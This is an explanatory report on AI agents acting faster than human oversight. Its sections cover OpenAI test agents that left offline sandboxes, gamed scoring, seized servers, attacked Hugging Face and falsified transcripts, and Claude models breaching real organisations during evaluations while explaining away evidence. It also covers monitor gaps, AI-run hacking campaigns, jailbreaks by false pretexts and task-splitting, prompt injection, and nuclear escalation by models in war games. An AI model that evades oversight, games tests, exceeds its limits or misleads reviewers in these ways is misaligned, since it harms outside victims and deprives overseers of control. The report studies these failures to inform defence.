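Staged release helps less with such errors, because a model that behaves well in a short trial with a few employees may still behave badly in rare situations later. The company may also use the model for research long before any public release, when rules that cover only released models do not yet apply.

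*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The company has shown that it can stop part of its AI development. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks.

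In August it placed further restrictions on work with its Astra model. The computing power used for that class of models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Restricting one model may therefore do little to reduce the total amount of work people have to check.

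## Have AI agents done harm at scale before anyone stopped them?

The agents that led OpenAI to pause part of its training in July 2026 had also broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hundreds of them worked together over a weekend that month to get into its systems, though no person had told them to. OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in began, although its staff had seen warning signs since May.

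### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must retrieve secret data, called a flag, by using one particular weakness. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198.

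OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. It had switched off safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

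Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that they broke in to steal the test's answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scoring software would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

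### What the agents did and what people knew

The right-hand column of this timeline relies mostly on OpenAI's own report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Went online from training runs that should have been offline | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access and an agent using a message board |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared server | A security alarm went off. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, saw the message board and advised that the run need not stop |
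| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI had allowed its cybersecurity tests to resume |
| 8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out on 13 July |
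| 16–17 July | Had turned to OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | An alarm went off, and staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Lost their remaining access as staff shut the test down | OpenAI recognised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

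OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. While investigating the alarm of 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### How long it took to notice

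OpenAI took about 55 days to get from the first sign on 26 May to the recognition on 20 July. The figure is approximate because OpenAI dates what its staff saw in May only to "around the same time". The recognition came nine days after the break-in began on 11 July.

Nine days is the better measure of how long detection took, because the harm to Hugging Face began on 11 July. The 55-day figure measures how long OpenAI had evidence of the underlying problem without understanding what it meant.

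Hugging Face had no warning but shut the agents out in less than three days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses AI to pick out real threats from daily security alerts. But the attack had already weakened considerably. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. If those agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack when its staff intervened on Monday.

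The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

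On the scale described earlier, this was a deviation, far below the $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control. But the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, so they could have done far more damage if their task had called for it.

### Was speed the problem?

OpenAI's staff had both evidence and time before the attack, so speed doesn't explain why the company failed to prevent it. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff investigated, correctly identified what the agents were doing, and let them continue. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

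The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so an alarm during one could have seemed like a sign that the test was working. The leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July also did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. All three alarms went off on weekends, which may have slowed the response.

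On 5 July OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and cancelled their credentials, but the agents were back online about a day after the tests resumed. The repair fixed one weakness in the server but didn't change how the agents behaved. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around broken tools or missing internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit.

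Missing monitoring was another cause. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI had expanded the monitoring by then, and its investigators had improved their monitor using what they had learned from the incident, so the claim doesn't show what the July software would have caught. An alert also would not have been enough by itself, as the events of 27 June had already shown.

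OpenAI also stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of its products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from those products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during the test. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from ordinary use of ChatGPT. The finding is less reassuring about research inside AI companies, where staff deliberately run the most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Those runs need closer supervision than a finished product, but in this case they received less supervision than a product would.

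Speed mattered much more once the attack was under way. On 11 July the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The clearest example comes from 19 July, when OpenAI's alarm worked:

- At 12:03 the monitoring tool raised the alarm.
- By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
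- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account.
- At 17:37 staff began to stop the test.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems therefore happened after the alarm. Five and a half hours was long enough for the agents to take over part of the company's cloud systems, though it is a short time for people to investigate an odd signal on a Sunday. OpenAI now expects a stop within 30 minutes after the most severe alerts, unless staff can show that the alarm was false. A stop that fast would have come before the agents read the secrets.

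People could have seen that something was wrong without reading everything the agents posted. The agents posted almost ten messages and files a minute for five days, more than any person could have followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,200 that used the message board. Reading the sample would have been the harder part, because each agent left such a long record.

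### Why the investigators needed AI to read the logs

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had written and done. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which AI models process text. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

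The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly, and the investigators found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time. They also found that the AI readers often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its conduct look better than it was.

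GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were obvious experiments, and subtler ones would have been harder to find, so the true share could be higher.

People can still check much of what an AI reader reports. If its report includes an agent posting stolen credentials on 10 July, an investigator can look up the message. Checking that the AI reader left out nothing important is far harder, because someone would have to read everything it didn't report. Review after the fact therefore gives stronger evidence that an incident happened than that no others did.

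AI agents helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work that would normally have taken days. But safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

The outside investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. The investigators could not run the experimental model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

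The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so investigators can't confirm OpenAI's account of the decision on 27 June or its claim that better monitoring would have given a day's warning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that those instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness.

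### Incidents that the victims did not notice

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. (A case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August is separate. As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access.)

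These incidents were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face and involved no cooperation between agents. In one, Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The public registry's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, which limited the harm before any person knew about it.

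People took far longer to notice. Anthropic found the earliest of the first three incidents about three months after it happened, and the fourth after about seven. The two victims it had managed to contact by the end of July had not detected anything. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was long enough for someone to step in, but nobody was monitoring the logs in real time. Speed therefore explains even less here than it does at OpenAI. One model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

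Anthropic's search also shows how hard it is to be sure that a review is complete. The first search, which relied on AI agents, covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. It found no other cases as severe. The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But with only four incidents to test it on, the scan's true catch rate could be as low as 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

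One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the worst of the four. It classified Claude's actions as harmless because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had made much the same mistake in July, when it said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own account of its reasons can be misled even if the transcript is complete and unaltered.

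In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not inform the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of roughly three months may include time between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its report, so it doesn't show how long OpenAI took to detect it. Either way, the officials responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach or warn anyone until they knew about it.

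## How do attackers use the gap between machine speed and human response?

No person ordered the attack on Hugging Face, but criminals and spies also direct AI agents at targets. They can exploit slow human response by finishing before defenders react, by flooding reviewers with work, or by giving false information to a system that decides without a person. The criminals in the insurance example combined false information with speed.

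### 395 victims in two days

PaperCut is software that schools and other organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker published an advisory about serious flaws in it. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, reconstructed how an attacker then used AI agents to exploit them. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

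The attacker started with an empty workspace at 14:44 UTC on 31 August. The agents studied the advisory, developed an attack and tested it. After 80 minutes the software paused for the attacker's permission to continue. At 18:39, just under four hours after the start, the agents broke into their first real victim, in Australia. By 21:00 they had domain administrator access there, which gives control of a network's accounts and computers.

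The main campaign began at 08:30 UTC the next day (4:30 a.m. in New York). Hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems, which GreyNoise traced to 395 named organisations in 48 countries.

Nobody could have stepped in during those 26 seconds, but the victims could have acted earlier. The advisory was four days old when the attacker began work, and a patched version was already available. An organisation that installed it promptly should have been safe from this attack. Those that had not patched had little time once the agents were inside. Where the attacker gained full control of a network, it took between 5 and 144 minutes.

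That happened at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of the named victims. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate analysis of files the attacker left exposed, describes the agents' notes on 291 failed targets. Some of those systems rejected the agents' changes, and others ran commands but refused to create an administrator account. A web firewall blocked the attack in at least one other case. GreyNoise also found that the attacker left some victims alone for days after breaking in, so the agents may have broken into more systems than the attacker had time to exploit.

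The figure of 12 probably understates the harm. The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, and the attacker could use or sell these later. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to steal data, install ransomware or pass the access to someone else.

The attacker also had trouble controlling the agents. The target list was supposed to exclude 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, but 20 of the compromised systems were in excluded countries.

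Blackpoint Cyber concluded that AI's main effect was to reduce the human effort required, since the attack used no new technique. The agents kept notes on each failure, corrected their own tools and tried again. A skilled team could have done the same work, but probably not against hundreds of targets in two days.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

A year earlier, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per operation, such as whether to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten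 minutes.

The spies had good reason to keep human operators involved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its output, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested. The company's report says the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Criminals also automated attacks long before language models existed. Anthropic did not name any victims, so outsiders cannot check its estimate of 80 to 90 per cent.

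The two campaigns' success rates are not comparable because the spies chose valuable and presumably well-defended targets, while the PaperCut attacker attacked whatever was vulnerable. The campaigns also differed in who could stop them. Anthropic noticed the spies' activity on its own service and banned their accounts over the following ten days. No company can do that when attackers run a downloadable model on their own computers.

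### How long defenders take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* measures how quickly more than 13,000 organisations patch flaws that attackers are known to use, as catalogued by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In 2025 the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days after detection, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent.

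Detecting an intruder also takes much longer than breaking in. In 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

| What happened | How long it took | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The PaperCut attacker built an attack and broke into a first victim | Just under 4 hours | GreyNoise |
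| The attacker went from a break-in to full control | 5 to 144 minutes, at 12 victims | GreyNoise |
| One criminal group passed its access to another | 22 seconds (median, 2025) | Kutscher |
| Someone discovered an intruder | 14 days (median, 2025) | Kutscher |
| An organisation fully patched a flaw known to be in use | 43 days (median, 2025) | Verizon |

All of these figures come from companies that sell security services.

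The time between a break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Groups that specialise in breaking in now often install the next group's software during the initial attack. A security team that treats the first alert as minor may therefore have no time to reconsider.

But attackers can also exploit slow detection by staying hidden for months. In cases of espionage and those where North Korean IT workers were hired under false identities, intruders stayed for a median of 122 days. Intruders like these gain more from staying unnoticed than from moving quickly.

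Verizon blames the decline in patching mainly on volume. The median organisation had 16 of the catalogued flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11. Across the organisations that the security company Qualys monitors, the number of instances (one flaw on one system) rose from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the median time to close an instance in Qualys's data held steady at nine days. This is much shorter than the 43 days to patch a flaw fully, probably because full patching requires fixing every affected system.

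Volume can explain only part of the delay. In each of the four years, 60 to 70 per cent of instances were still open after a week, even though the number of instances grew almost eightfold. If workload were the only cause, organisations should have closed a much larger share in the first week in 2022, when they had fewer to deal with. They probably spend part of that week testing patches, getting approval and waiting for a time when they can restart systems. Volume better explains the later delays, since the share still open after 28 days rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

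Sometimes the attackers' speed hardly matters. Of the flaws that attackers exploit almost every day, 80 per cent were registered before 2024, so organisations had roughly two years' notice. Sivesind (2026), in *Verizon DBIR 2026*, quotes a software-security executive as saying that speed "was never the bottleneck" with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. Many teams could not find every program that contained it.

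### Why "time to exploit" figures disagree

Security companies often publish a "time to exploit", which is meant to show how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public. For 2025, they do not even agree on whether the number is positive:

- Mandiant's mean was −7 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.
- Rapid7 (2026) reported a median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5.
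- Rapid7's mean was 28.5 days, according to CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026).
- Flashpoint's average was 44 days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*.

All three companies sell protection against such attacks and may benefit from alarming numbers, but much of their disagreement comes from how they calculate the average. Suppose attackers first use one flaw 60 days before its publication, another on the day of publication, and three more 3, 5 and 192 days afterwards. The median is 3 days, but the mean is 28 days because of the one slow case. Without that case, the mean is −13 days, or 13 days before publication.

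The start and end points matter just as much. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch. If the patches in this example came out ten days after publication, counting from the patch would change the median from 3 days to −7. For its median, Rapid7 counts until CISA lists the flaw as exploited, which may be some time after the first attack.

Long-term trends are even less reliable. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, measures the time from a flaw's publication to the earliest sign of an exploit in its sources. Its average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to −23 hours in 2026, according to the security company StackHawk. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that hardly anyone tracked exploitation systematically in the early years. CISA's catalogue, for example, began only in November 2021. If attackers used a flaw within a week of its publication in 2018 but the first record dates from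 2021, the flaw appears to have gone unused for three years. Recent averages can look too short because a flaw published in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 is not in the data yet.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders have been told about it. Penligent's *Zero-Day Exploits Are Breaking Vulnerability Management* cites a count by the company VulnCheck, which added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23 per cent of them on or before the day the flaws were published. Faster patching could not have prevented those first attacks, but defenders had at least some warning for the other 77 per cent.

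### Flooding the people who review

In September 2022 an intruder with an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor ignored or refused the first ones but eventually accepted one. Refusing a request takes a few seconds, so the contractor had time to refuse. The intruder caused the approval fatigue described earlier by repeating the requests, and did not need AI to do it.

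AI makes it easier to flood reviewers with material that takes work to check. Many software projects have paid outsiders for reports of security flaws, and someone has to investigate each report. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of two of these reward programmes to backlogs. One belonged to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. The lead developer of cURL had complained in 2025 about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The senders probably wanted the reward money and did not mean to shut the programmes down.

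An attacker could deliberately overload human reviewers with fake cases. At the approval desk in the earlier queue example, nine fake cases an hour would be enough to raise the average delay from six minutes to an hour. If payments went out automatically after 30 minutes, most would then escape review, while holding every payment for approval would delay honest customers. The company could avoid both harms only by adding review capacity or filtering out the fake cases without taking up much of the reviewers' time.

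### Giving false information to the system that decides

Claude normally decides whether to help with a request without a person reviewing that decision. The spies in the 2025 campaign got around its refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude had no way to check who they were. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on for so long, which suggests the evidence was in the overall pattern and not in any one request.

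A stricter model would not necessarily solve this, because safety filters can also block defenders by mistake, as they did with Hugging Face's investigators. Without independent evidence of who is asking, any rule that stops more attackers will probably block more defenders too.

Navinder Sarao, the trader charged over the Flash Crash, had deceived trading programs in a similar way. Many programs use the orders waiting in a market to predict the price, and his fake sell orders made selling interest look greater than it was.

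Attackers have also begun to give instructions to their victims' AI tools. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. Mandiant saw it look for AI tools installed on a victim's computer and give them prepared instructions to search for configuration files. In a related technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or document and waits for an AI agent to read and follow them.

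Fraudsters deceive people too, for example by impersonating a colleague on the phone, but an automated system repeats the same mistake more consistently. A human clerk might approve one false hospital letter and question the next, but software that accepts one letter in a certain format will usually accept 5,000. A faster alarm helps only if something looks wrong, so the insurer would do better to check a few letters with the hospitals that supposedly sent them.

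### Have faster attacks done more damage?

Attacks that exploit security flaws have become more common. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20 to 31 per cent.

The evidence on damage is weaker and more mixed. Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's report, up from 44 per cent, but 69 per cent of victims did not pay, and the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. According to a briefing for security teams quoted on the *Zero Day Clock* page, faster exploitation has not yet caused "a proportional increase in the impact", and many of the most serious recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or compromised suppliers. None of these sources measures total losses, which would include lost business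 and repairs as well as ransoms.

AI also seems to have played a limited part up to the end of 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught between March 2025 and February 2026. Less than 2.5 per cent of the techniques these users sought help with were rare. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted methods of getting in, yet its share of actual breaches stayed at 16 per cent. That suggests AI had not made phishing much more successful against organisations, although the share would also have stayed constant if breaches by every method had grown equally.

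Most of this evidence predates the models available in late 2026, so it cannot rule out a later rise. The PaperCut campaign shows that one attacker can now reach hundreds of organisations in two days, but the eventual damage is unknown.

Damage may grow more slowly than the speed of attacks partly because defenders automate too. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion among its daily alerts, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the spies' activity. Abbasi argues that organisations should go further and let software patch some flaws without waiting for a person, a service that Qualys has a commercial interest in promoting.

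Automatic patching would have closed the four-day window before the PaperCut attack, but automatic updates can also do damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had to be repaired by hand. Releasing the update in stages would probably have exposed the fault early, but it would also have left most computers unprotected for a little longer.

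## Could decisions at machine speed start or widen a war?

CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, and technicians repaired the computers, but an unreviewed error in war may be impossible to undo. If a missile hits the wrong aircraft, the deaths are permanent, and the state that fired it does not control its opponent, which may fire back before anyone explains the mistake.

### The flash war argument

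Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that drafted its first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a *flash war*, by analogy with the stock market's Flash Crash. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the pressure behind it. When one side's forces react faster, the other side has to speed up too. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A state lets software decide how to answer certain attacks, because waiting for a person's approval could lose the fight.
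2. Its rival finds its own approvals too slow and does the same.
3. Both keep their rules secret, so nobody can test how the two systems behave together.
4. A sensor error sets off a shot, which the other side's system correctly detects as an attack and answers.
5. The exchange spreads before leaders on either side know how it began.

Stock exchanges can pause trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. No authority has power over two armies the way an exchange has power over its traders.

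Whether such an exchange grows depends on the size of each reply relative to the attack before it, not on speed alone. Suppose two drone fleets each answer an attack in ten seconds. If every reply is 1.5 times as large as the attack before it, the firing is 11 times as heavy after a minute and 130 times as heavy after two, unless the drones run out of ammunition. If every reply is only 0.8 times as large, the firing falls to 7 per cent of its original level after two minutes. Speed matters because it determines whether leaders can step in before the exchange grows.

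Some weapons can already fire without approval for each shot. The Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's book *Army of None* gives two examples. The US Navy's Aegis system has a mode in which it launches missiles at whatever it has identified as hostile, though its operators can abort. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area, searches for enemy radars and strikes them by itself. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist in June 2026 that drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has confirmed this.

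There is no documented flash war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) mocks the idea that war at machine speed is "just 10 years away, and it always will be", and observes that armies have meanwhile become more dependent on information systems and worse at coordinating them. Governments are investing, however. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a command to bring US military drone operations together. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is evidence for the first two steps of the argument, but not for the last two.

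### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The closest real cases involve the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

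The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. Lack of time was therefore one of several causes. The software's criteria for that kind of missile were too broad, the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms.

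Ten days later another battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book, its commander ordered the launchers to "ready" but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The commander was supervising the weapon and believed she was only preparing it to fire. More time to think would have helped only if she had also known that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

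In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, explained why rare faults had become deadly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while up to 60 Patriot units were deployed, which gave the units millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which encourages automation bias. Neither shooting led to a wider war, because the victims were allies who had no reason to shoot back.

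### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite signals indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flare of rocket engines.

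Petrov later admitted that he had been far from certain, but explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not fully trust the new system. None of these reasons came from the satellite data. A second program that checked only the satellite signal might have confirmed the alarm, while one that also checked radar and the angle of the sun might have rejected it.

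He had no authority to launch anything. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to retaliate, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war is uncertain. The case shows that one reviewer with independent evidence can stop a machine's error from reaching leaders, but not how many other officers would have made the same choice.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

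In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system named Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could reveal a mistaken identity if the target was a woman, but it could not show whether a man belonged to an armed group.

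The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 10 per cent were wrong, and approved the system anyway. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked in error, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

The army denied using an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Outsiders have not had access to the records that could settle the dispute.

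If the officers' account is accurate, the army could have spent more than seconds reviewing each target, even with so many to review. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. By the officers' account, the army chose not to delay strikes for a slower review, though it knew the error rate in advance.

### Language models in crisis games

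Militaries are adopting the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Researchers have therefore begun to test how such models behave in simulated crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built an early war game in which copies of a model played rival nations. All five models they tested, which are now long out of date, escalated in some form, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

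In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed a threshold.

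| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Payne's game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell when this had happened. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, although the model had already chosen severe nuclear options. These accidents resemble the fourth step of the flash war argument, in which one side mistakes the other's error for a deliberate attack.

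GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The deadline was also a final turn, not a limit on thinking time. The games therefore measure which actions models will take but provide little evidence about the effect of speed.

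League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their models set their own goals and could describe any move. In two versions of a border crisis, the models found a way to end the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may depend more on a game's objectives than on the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

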